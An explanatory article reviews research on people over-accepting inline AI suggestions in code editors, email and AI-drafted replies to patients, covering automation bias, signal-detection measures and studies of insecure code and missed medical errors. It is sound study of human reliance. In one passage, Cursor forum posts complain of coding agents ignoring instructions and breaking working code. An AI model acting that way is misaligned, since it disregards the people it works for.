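# Over-acceptance of inline AI suggestions and how models should signal uncertainty

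## Inline suggestions and how to measure over-acceptance

An inline suggestion is machine-written text or code that appears where a person is working. The person can accept it with one key or click, edit it, or ignore it. Code editors usually show these suggestions as greyed-out text after the cursor. Email programs show them as a proposed end to a sentence or as a ready-made reply.

Most of these suggestions save some typing, but some are wrong, and people accept a share of the wrong ones. Over-acceptance means accepting a suggestion that one should have rejected or changed, while under-acceptance means rejecting one that was right and useful. Developers can try to reduce over-acceptance with an uncertainty mark, which is any visible sign that a suggestion may be wrong, such as a highlight, a score or a hedge. Evaluating such a mark requires measuring both errors, because a tool that discourages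 people from accepting any suggestion will also reduce over-acceptance.

### From tokens to the Tab key

The language models behind these tools process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token in English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a phrase, a line or a whole function. A token's generation probability is the probability the model assigned to it at the step when the software picked it.

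*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail one such system, which finishes sentences in Google's email service. Its model received the words typed so far, along with the subject line, the previous message, the date and the user's locale. The software kept several candidate continuations, extended each with its most likely next tokens and discarded all but the best. A candidate was complete when it reached a punctuation mark, an end marker or a length limit. Users saw only the top candidate, and only when its average log probability per token exceeded a threshold. The system had to answer 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds, which left little time for checks.

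Code completion works similarly, except that the model usually has text on both sides of the cursor and must fill the gap. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the inline suggestions of Copilot, its coding assistant, the software collects the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files, sends them to a language model as a prompt, filters the output and displays what remains in a style distinct from the user's own code. A suggestion enters the file only when the user accepts it.

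The model predicts likely text, which can be wrong. GitHub warns that Copilot may produce code that looks valid but is incorrect, or that does something other than what the developer intended. Some errors are easy to see. In one example from GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a model wrote "dataet" for "dataset" and the editor underlined it in red. The editor doesn't underline a reversed comparison that runs without an error.

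Accepting an inline suggestion takes almost no effort. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, Tab accepts the dimmed text, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut accepts only the next word, according to the current guide, *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. The editor can also propose a change elsewhere in the file, where pressing Tab once jumps to the change and pressing it again applies it. Tab also accepts Smart Compose suggestions in Gmail. The feature is on by default, and Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* cautions that it may not always predict factually correct information. Gmail's Suggested Replies, which Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced as free for everyone, drafts a whole one-click reply in the user's own style, which the user can edit before sending.

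By 2026 agents, which carry out a task and write whole changes themselves, had overtaken inline suggestions as the main way that AI wrote code. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that among more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. In the same survey, agents wrote about 47% of the average respondent's code, developers and AI wrote another 38% together, and developers wrote 27% by hand, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). (The averages exceed 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) In March 2025 the code editor Cursor still had 2.5 times as many users of Tab completion as of agents, but a year later its maker rebuilt the interface around agents (InfoQ, 2026). People who want to keep writing the code themselves still use inline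 suggestions, and inline suggestions in email reach far more people than coding tools do.

### Automation bias

Psychologists described the error underlying over-acceptance in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace dials, fly with imperfect automated aids. They used the term automation bias for the errors that follow when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when people rely on the cue instead of checking for themselves.

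The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. Inline tools can also lead to errors of omission, which are easier to overlook. For example, an editor may suggest updates to four of the five places that call a changed function, and a programmer who follows the suggestions never looks at the fifth. Marking uncertain words can also cause errors of omission, because a reader who has learned to check the highlighted words may stop checking the rest.

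*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that shows how strong the effect can be. The students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six occasions the gauges or map contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those six recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

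These students underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were about 82% accurate when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it against better evidence on the same screen. Overall, the aid helped. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it caused but reduced the total number of correct responses.

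Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students. For half of them, the word "Verify" accompanied every directive from the aid, but it changed neither error rate. Training in which the experimenters insisted that participants verify each directive brought no reliable gain either. Training that explained the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 wrong directives followed out of six, but did not change omission errors. The "Verify" result may be useful to anyone designing an uncertainty mark, because a label attached to every directive doesn't show which one is wrong.

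Expertise gives some protection against over-acceptance, but far from enough. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that researchers had set to give wrong readings on some scans. On those scans, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced readers fell from around 80% to about 22%. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell to 45%.

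Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both automation bias and complacency, the slackening of a person's monitoring, in terms of attention. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between misuse and disuse to language models and stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. A programmer who distrusts a tool but accepts its insecure code to save time has still over-relied on it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people accepted.

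### Four outcomes, and why acceptance rate hides two of them

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions, 800 right and 200 wrong, and users accept 480 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (800) | 480, correct acceptance | 320, under-acceptance |
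| Wrong (200) | 60, over-acceptance | 140, correct rejection |

The over-acceptance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that users accept, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The under-acceptance rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject, 320 of 800, or 40%.

The acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions that users accept, here 540 of 1,000, or 54%. It is the easiest of these figures to collect because it requires only counting key presses, not checking whether suggestions were right, but for the same reason it cannot reveal over-acceptance. The rate would also be 54% if users accepted 540 right suggestions and no wrong ones, or 340 right ones and all 200 wrong ones.

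In 2022 GitHub reported, without other measures, that developers had accepted 26% of Copilot's completions. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* treated that as a poor result. A weak tool could produce that figure, but so could a useful tool with selective users. GitHub has since acknowledged that optimising for acceptance can also favour many short, simple suggestions, and it now tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code as well. A newer model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and accepted-and-retained characters by 20%. Better suggestions are the most likely explanation for both increases, but both numbers would also rise if wrong suggestions had become more convincing.

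Another possible measure is the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong, here 60 of 540, or 11%. A company has good reason to watch it because it describes what ends up in the finished work, but it depends on the model's quality as well as the user's judgment. If a better model got only 50 of 1,000 suggestions wrong, and users still accepted 60% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, the share would drop below 3%. It would drop because users saw fewer errors, even though they were no better at catching them and the over-acceptance rate was still 30%.

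The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and one's own judgment when it is wrong. Strictly, measuring this requires knowing what the person would have done alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods. Where participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, it takes only the cases in which the two disagreed and counts how often people switched to correct advice and to incorrect advice. Where they gave no initial answer, it compares people who received advice with a control group who did not, and divides the actual shift in their decisions by the possible shift. If 70% of the control group answered a question correctly and only 49% of those given wrong advice did, the advice moved 21 points out of a possible 70, a rate of 30%. Inline suggestions nearly always require the control-group method, because the grey text tends to appear before users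 have finished forming their own thought.

### Caution and discrimination

Suppose the developer tests two uncertainty marks on the same 1,000 suggestions. With Mark X, users accept 376 right suggestions and 40 wrong ones. With Mark Y, they accept 480 right and 30 wrong.

| | Right accepted (of 800) | Wrong accepted (of 200) | Acceptance rate | Over-acceptance rate | Under-acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
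| No mark | 480 | 60 | 54% | 30% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Mark X | 376 | 40 | 42% | 20% | 53% | 0.77 |
| Mark Y | 480 | 30 | 51% | 15% | 40% | 1.29 |

Both marks reduce over-acceptance, so a company that reported only that rate could call either a success. But Mark X has made users warier of all suggestions, preventing 20 wrong acceptances and 104 right ones. Mark Y prevents 30 wrong acceptances without reducing the number of right ones.

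Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two effects. In this theory, each suggestion gives the user an impression of how sound it looks. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right suggestions and one for wrong ones, and right suggestions look sounder on average. The user accepts any suggestion that looks sounder than some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' spread. Caution is the position of the threshold, which a user can raise without getting any better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

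The formula needs only two of the rates above. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a language model's decisions about when to act, gives it in the standard form:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of right suggestions that users accept, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept, which is the over-acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. A d′ of zero would mean that users accept wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. With no mark, H is 0.60 and F is 0.30, so d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78. Mark X gives almost the same result, −0.08 − (−0.84), or about 0.77. Mark Y gives 0.25 − (−1.04), or about 1.29.

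Caution has its own measure, the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Higher values of c mean more reluctance to accept. The value is 0.14 without a mark, 0.46 with Mark X and 0.39 with Mark Y. It rises under Mark Y even though users accept as many right suggestions as before, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when wrong suggestions become easier to spot. The two marks would therefore seem to have much the same effect if judged by c alone.

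Mark X stops about five right suggestions for every wrong one. A developer might accept that tradeoff in code that handles passwords or payments, where one bad line can cause far more trouble than typing five lines by hand, but hardly anyone would accept it in routine email. Since a developer can easily get more caution by showing fewer suggestions or asking users to be careful, an uncertainty mark is worth adding only if it improves discrimination, the ability of users to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

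The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same spread. When they do not, a change of threshold alone can shift d′ slightly. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which does not depend on bell-shaped curves. The formula can also fail with small samples, because a tester who rejects all ten wrong suggestions has an F of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so that zero out of ten becomes 0.5 out of 11. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this fix when testing whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Even with 1,000 suggestions, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.1, and more if a few users made most of the decisions. The gap between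 0.78 and 0.77 is therefore well within sampling error, while the gap between 0.78 and 1.29 is too large to put down to chance.

### Deciding which suggestions were wrong

None of these rates exists until someone decides which suggestions were wrong. There are four common ways of deciding, and each misses something.

Researchers can measure over-acceptance by planting errors and checking whether users keep them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers while 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They then measured how much of it remained in the participants' final work. With this method, researchers know exactly what was wrong, and every participant faces the same errors. But the researchers also choose the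 errors, and if these are easier to spot than a model's natural ones, users will look more careful than they are.

Developers can run tests on suggested code, but prose has no equivalent check. GitHub inserts suggestions into existing projects and measures how often the resulting code builds and passes its tests. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but a test catches only the faults that its writer thought of, and GitHub notes that the results do not always match what developers prefer.

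Expert reviewers can judge things that no test covers, such as whether a drafted reply makes a promise the sender didn't intend. They are slow, and they can disagree. GitHub uses specialists in particular programming languages for part of this work, and has a separate language model score completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. A language model can review far more suggestions than people, but it may miss the same problems as the model it is judging.

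The last method is to track what users do after they accept a suggestion. If they soon delete or rewrite it, it was probably wrong. Companies can collect this evidence from ordinary use on a large scale, but it misses the cases that matter most for over-acceptance, because a wrong suggestion that nobody notices stays in the text and counts as right. The method can also count a good suggestion as wrong when a user edits it after a change of mind.

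Rejected suggestions leave no later edits to examine, so under-acceptance needs a different measure. One option is to compare the suggestion with what the user typed instead. Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison to choose between models, checking how often a predicted phrase exactly matched the words in a real email. The match rate was about 85% for one-word predictions and between 32% and 44% for five-word predictions, depending on the model. Many of the mismatches must have been good alternative wordings, so exact matching makes suggestions look worse than they are.

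When over-acceptance is measured also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, and many programmers accept a nearly right block intending to fix it. A log that stops at the Tab key counts this as over-acceptance, but an inspection of the finished file does not if the programmer has fixed the block. Liu and colleagues argue that final results cannot distinguish someone who weighed the effort of checking and chose to rely on the tool from someone who never thought about it. Marking the doubtful line makes checking easier for the first person, but it can help the second only if they notice the mark.

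## What studies of code completion show

Programmers accept code they should reject, though most of the evidence is indirect. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (*Lost at C*, 2022) counted how often students accepted suggestions containing a particular bug, which is close to an over-acceptance rate. Other researchers recorded what programmers said aloud, where they looked, which suggestions they accepted or how secure their finished code was. Over-acceptance is a likely explanation for much of what they found, though usually not the only one.

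Most of these experiments used Codex, the OpenAI model behind early versions of Copilot. Its error rates are out of date, but the habits the researchers observed may persist.

### Accepting first and checking later

A log shows that a programmer pressed Tab, but not whether they had read the suggestion. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) therefore had programmers review their own sessions. The 21 participants, who were engineers, researchers and interns at one large organisation, did a 20-minute task, usually in Python, with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Straight afterwards, they watched a recording and labelled what they had been doing in each short stretch. The labels included writing new code, checking a suggestion and "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later.

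Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed. They used the label for deferred thought 61 times. They later edited an accepted suggestion 53% of the time if they had deferred checking it and 18% of the time if they had checked it first.

Participants had practical reasons to accept suggestions early, so deferring was not simply laziness. The deferred suggestions were also about as long as the others. Some participants wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. Others were receiving a block one line at a time and could not judge a line that called a function Copilot had not yet written. Such incomplete code needs more editing anyway, which may account for part of the gap between 53% and 18%.

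The 47% of deferred suggestions that participants never edited matter most here, because some of them may have gone unchecked. Participants went straight on to check a deferred suggestion only 53% of the time, though they may have returned to others later. Checking suggestions still took up 22% of the average session, more than any other activity, so participants were not careless overall. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting only accepted suggestions that survive for some period, such as ten minutes, because deferral inflates the acceptance rate.

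Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, measured how much inserted code remained at the end of a task. They logged ten students using Amazon's CodeWhisperer on three sets of Python problems of increasing difficulty. The students inserted 1,552 generated lines, of which 811 (52%) matched a line in the files they submitted. The share was 39% in the easiest set, 58% in the middle set and 65% in the hardest.

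The researchers suggest that the students grew more confident in the tool. Another possibility is that students who struggled with a problem were also less able to correct the tool's answer to it. The logs do not record which of the surviving lines were right, so they are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

### How closely programmers read suggested code

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, used an eye tracker to measure how much attention programmers give to suggested code. Twenty-one computer science students worked on a text version of the game Minesweeper, each spending 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. In the session with a partner, each student typed for 10 minutes and watched the partner type for 10. Fifteen students produced usable eye-tracking data.

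| Average per word or symbol of code | With Copilot | Watching a partner type | Typing with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time looking at it | 585 ms | 664 ms | 696 ms |
| Number of times the eye stopped on it | 2.10 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

The most useful comparison is between using Copilot and watching a partner, since in both cases students were reading code they had not written. They spent about 12% less time on each word or symbol with Copilot than when watching a partner. The Copilot code does not seem to have been easier to read, since five programmers who did not know where the snippets came from gave it the same average readability score as the code from the watching sessions.

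A 12% drop is modest, and the Copilot figure includes code that students typed themselves. Al Madi saw some participants accept suggestions with little or no inspection, and says the eye-tracking result may be a sign of automation bias. But the experiment did not test whether students who looked less also missed more errors.

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analyzed what programmers said as they worked. They gave 19 students at Saarland University 45 minutes to write missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Twelve worked in pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with Copilot and thought aloud. The researchers divided the transcripts into episodes in which somebody tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and classified how each ended. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person understood the answer, and in "trust"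 if they accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "Fine with me".

The pairs had 210 episodes and the Copilot users had 126. The share ending in trust was more than twice as high among the Copilot users. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor whose team ran the study, attributed the difference to "a certain degree of complacency".

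The result fits the eye-tracking data, but the study was small and, though recent, used Codex. All 336 episodes came from 13 sessions, so a few trusting students could account for much of the difference. One person classified the episodes, and four others checked a sample. The comparison also favours the pairs, because a student working alone has no partner to question or explain things to, and can accept an answer while saying very little.

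Trusting a suggestion sometimes helped. Most of the Copilot users had never worked with the project's database library, and most forgot the command that saves changes. Copilot often suggested it, and students who read the suggestion realised that their other functions needed it too. They would have missed that help if they had rejected everything they did not already understand.

### What makes acceptance more likely

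In *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) analysed a million multi-line suggestions that about 59,000 developers saw at Google. This let them examine which circumstances affect acceptance across a whole company, which small laboratory studies cannot show. They had first interviewed 12 developers, who said they trusted suggestions less when the code was long, the task was critical, or they did not know the language well enough to judge.

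The researchers then estimated how each factor changed the odds of acceptance, holding the others constant. Odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. The last column below converts each odds ratio into the percentage chance of acceptance for a suggestion that would otherwise have had a 50% chance.

| Circumstance | Odds ratio | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer certified in the company's style rules for the language | 1.305 | 57% |
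| Model's score for the suggestion one standard deviation higher | 1.231 | 55% |
| Developer employed for under six months, compared with one to three years | 1.073 | 52% |
| No recent use of the language, compared with moderate use | 0.909 | 48% |
| Suggestion in a test file | 0.792 | 44% |
| Short or long suggestion, compared with medium length | about 0.78 | 44% |

Developers who knew a language well accepted more suggestions in it, perhaps because they were better at recognising good code. Another explanation, from Brown and colleagues, is that the model had learned from code that followed Google's style rules, so its suggestions looked right to people trained in those rules. If so, some experts may have been accepting code partly for its style, which is weak evidence that it works.

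The priority of the task made no significant difference, although the interviewed developers had said they were warier with critical work. Priority is only a rough measure of how much damage a bug could do, since a bug in a routine change that affects passwords may do more harm than one in an urgent feature. Even so, the result gives no sign that developers become more selective when the stakes rise.

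Developers accepted only half of the suggestions that the model was extremely confident they would accept. Some tools use such predictions to decide which suggestions to show. The logs do not record whether a suggestion was right or whether the developer kept it, so the study explains acceptance but does not show whether any of these factors raises or lowers over-acceptance.

A suggestion can influence code even when the programmer doesn't press Tab to accept it. In *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell studied the names programmers give to parts of a program. Twelve computer science undergraduates defined interfaces in Java, which meant choosing names for objects and their actions. Each student did one task with Copilot working normally, one with suggestions they could see but had to type out, and one without Copilot.

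The researchers measured how varied the names were, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of students who gave a concept the name $i$. Four students named each concept in each condition, so H is 0 bits if they all chose the same name and 2 bits if they all chose different ones. For an interface that reads and writes data, all four students with Copilot and all four who could only see its suggestions chose `DataSource`. The four without Copilot chose `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

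Across all the concepts, average entropy was 1.04 bits higher without Copilot than with it, and 0.90 bits higher than when students had to type out the suggestions. The two Copilot conditions did not differ significantly. Requiring students to type a suggestion therefore did little to reduce its influence, at least for something as short as a name.

Students replaced the name Copilot suggested 11% of the time when they could accept it by pressing a key and 20% of the time when they had to type it. Without Copilot, they replaced their own first choice 26% of the time. Three students said they could have improved on Copilot's names but "it just wasn't worth the effort".

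This is hard to call over-acceptance, because predictable names are often good. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot chose the name `Movable`. Students without it chose names ranging from the vague `Move` to the precise `TakesSingleStep`. Copilot seems to have prevented some bad names and some excellent ones, although only one researcher compared their quality, and only informally.

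### Two security experiments

Security flaws are easier to judge than names, and two experiments from 2022 tested whether AI assistance leads programmers to introduce more of them. People often cite the two experiments for opposite conclusions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Most were students, and 15% were professionals. All 47 could search the web, but only 33 could use Codex. Codex appeared in a separate panel, where participants typed a request and copied code from the answer, so the study did not test inline suggestions.

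| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with Codex did worse on four of the five tasks, but on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without Codex did. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

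One participant asked Codex for code to sign a message, added a missing import, wrote tests and submitted the answer once it passed. The tests checked that the code worked, but it was still insecure. In the database task, Codex often joined the user's input directly onto the command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Participants without security experience copied 25% of Codex's answers to that task, compared with 7% for those with experience. For message signing, the shares were almost equal, at 15% without experience and 17% with it, so security experience did not always make people more selective.

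The size of the effect is uncertain. The group without Codex had 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The published copying rates also do not measure over-acceptance directly, because they do not separate secure answers from insecure ones.

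Sandoval and colleagues tested inline suggestions by giving 58 students up to two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping-list program. Half the students received grey suggestions from Codex in an editor modelled on Copilot. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together and marked the security bugs, without knowing which group each submission came from.

The researchers tested whether assisted students produced at most 10% more severe bugs per line than unassisted students. The data supported this for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed basic tests, the evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), even though assisted students averaged fewer severe bugs per line. The 10% figure was a limit the researchers set in advance, not a measured increase, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes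 the result as 10% more bugs.

Measuring bugs per line also favored the assisted group, because its members wrote more code (an average of 281 lines compared with 248), which lowers the rate for any given number of bugs. Per function that compiled, they had a slightly higher number of severe bugs, 2.21 compared with 2.09. The experiment supports the claim that Codex added little harm, but not that it made code safer.

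| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of AI code | Separate panel, copied by hand | Inline suggestions |
| Work | Short tasks in three languages | Connected functions in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Common faults | Unsafe libraries, missing checks on input | Errors in handling memory |
| Main measure | Share of people with a secure answer | Severe bugs per line |
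| Statistical question | Is there a difference? | Is any increase below 10%? |

The two experiments probably disagree mostly because they looked at different kinds of fault. Memory errors are easy to make in C, and the students without Codex made plenty of them. Codex's suggestions supplied about 34% of the assisted group's code and 36% of that group's bugs, so its bugs largely replaced ones the students would have written themselves. The two experiments agree where they overlap, since the C task was the one on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm.

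In the Python and JavaScript tasks, the alternative to Codex was often a web search. Some participants found the missing check for the folder task that way, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. A wrong suggestion is likely to do more damage when it replaces a search than when it replaces a first attempt that would have been just as faulty.

Programmers can over-accept suggestions even when the assistant adds little harm overall. Sandoval and colleagues traced one bug through their logs, in which the program stores the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If another part of the program later releases that memory, the list will point to invalid data. The researchers give figures for 24 assisted students whose finished code contained the bug. In total, Codex suggested it to these students 230 times, and they accepted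 it 53 times, or 23%.

That percentage makes the students look more careful than they were. Codex offered the same bug repeatedly, and accepting it once is enough to put it in the program. One student was offered it 69 times and accepted it five times. Of the 22 students who received the bug in a suggestion, 20 accepted it at least once. However, this count leaves out the five assisted students whose finished code did not contain the bug, some of whom may have rejected it every time. There is also no matching figure for correct suggestions, so it is impossible to calculate d′ and find out whether students could tell buggy suggestions from correct ones.

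Editing did not reliably remove bugs. A fifth of the assisted group's security bugs were in suggestions that students had accepted and then modified. For instance, they might rename a variable and leave the fault in place. A measure that treats every edit as a sign of careful checking would therefore overstate how much checking took place. Sandoval and colleagues propose highlighting problematic lines so that programmers check them as they work.

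### Stronger models and agents

Suggestions were already becoming more secure soon after these experiments. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. This leaves developers with less insecure code to accept, but does not by itself lower the over-acceptance rate.

Models in late 2026 make far fewer simple mistakes than Codex did. Programmers might get better at catching the remaining errors because there are fewer to look for, or worse because those errors are subtler and a long run of good suggestions gives programmers less reason to check. Skitka's cockpit experiments make the second outcome plausible, since students followed a usually reliable aid even when accurate gauges contradicted it. The Codex experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

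Agents also change what a programmer accepts, since an agent may edit several files before anyone reads the result. Checking code after it is written, one of several habits Mozannar and colleagues recorded, becomes the normal way of working.

Users notice some of the agents' failures. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) analysed 14,714 posts from the forum of the code editor Cursor, written between August 2023 and November 2025. Of the 395 posts about the reliability of agents, 81% were negative, with complaints about endless loops, ignored instructions and new faults in code that had worked. However, the posts cannot show how many wrong changes users approved without noticing.

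## What studies of suggested text in writing and messages show

Suggested text can do harm by leading writers to accept a false statement, use wording they would not have chosen, or change their opinions. Only accepting a false statement clearly counts as over-acceptance, because a reviewer can check whether the statement is true. Wording and opinions can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, so researchers mostly compare people who wrote with suggestions and people who wrote without them.

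### Planted errors in replies to patients

The clearest figures on false statements come from medicine. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help draft replies to questions patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor is supposed to read and correct each draft before sending it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

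PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, an over-acceptance rate of about 67%. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in, much as some of Sandoval's students edited insecure code without removing the flaw.

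Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. In a clinic, doctors might miss a larger share of errors if errors are rarer there, or a smaller share because the patients are real. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the child's condition when writing unaided.

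In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists wrote unaided replies to simulated messages from cancer patients, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The content of the edited drafts did not differ significantly from that of the originals, but it differed sharply from that of the unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in.

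The doctors also agreed with one another more when they started from a draft. Their agreement on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That could be an improvement, since a busy doctor's 34 words may leave out things a patient would like to know, but it also suggests that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the case along with its phrasing. The oncologists judged that a draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

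Clinicians often reject AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a non-English-speaking hospital chose the draft as a starting point 58% of the time. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it ended up in the reply. These acceptance rates don't measure how many of the accepted drafts were wrong.

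*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in the drafts. The drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 across all drafts. Clinicians therefore seem to have some ability to tell good drafts from bad, although they may have rejected many for their tone or length and avoided the errors by luck. Errors of omission, such as failing to tell the patient when to seek urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. Two of Biro's four errors were also omissions. These are hard to catch because the doctor has to think of something that isn't on the screen, and highlighting doubtful words would help little because the missing text isn't there to highlight.

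In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Telling the model what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Many of the edits adapted a generic answer to local practice or to what patients expected, so an edit did not always mean that the draft was wrong.

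Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying about 70% of the content that AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had already run into errors verified more. Some clinicians may sensibly skip passages that they know rarely go wrong, but the survey results don't show whether they left content unchecked for this reason or out of complacency.

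### Errors that a spell checker does not flag

Spelling and grammar checkers mark possible errors in a person's own text, so they were an early way to test how writers treat marked and unmarked words. Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues had students proofread a one-page business letter in Microsoft Word, with the checker on for half of them. *Beware the spelling checker*, a news item about the experiment, gives average errors for the 33 undergraduates, grouped by verbal score on the SAT college entrance test.

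| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 |

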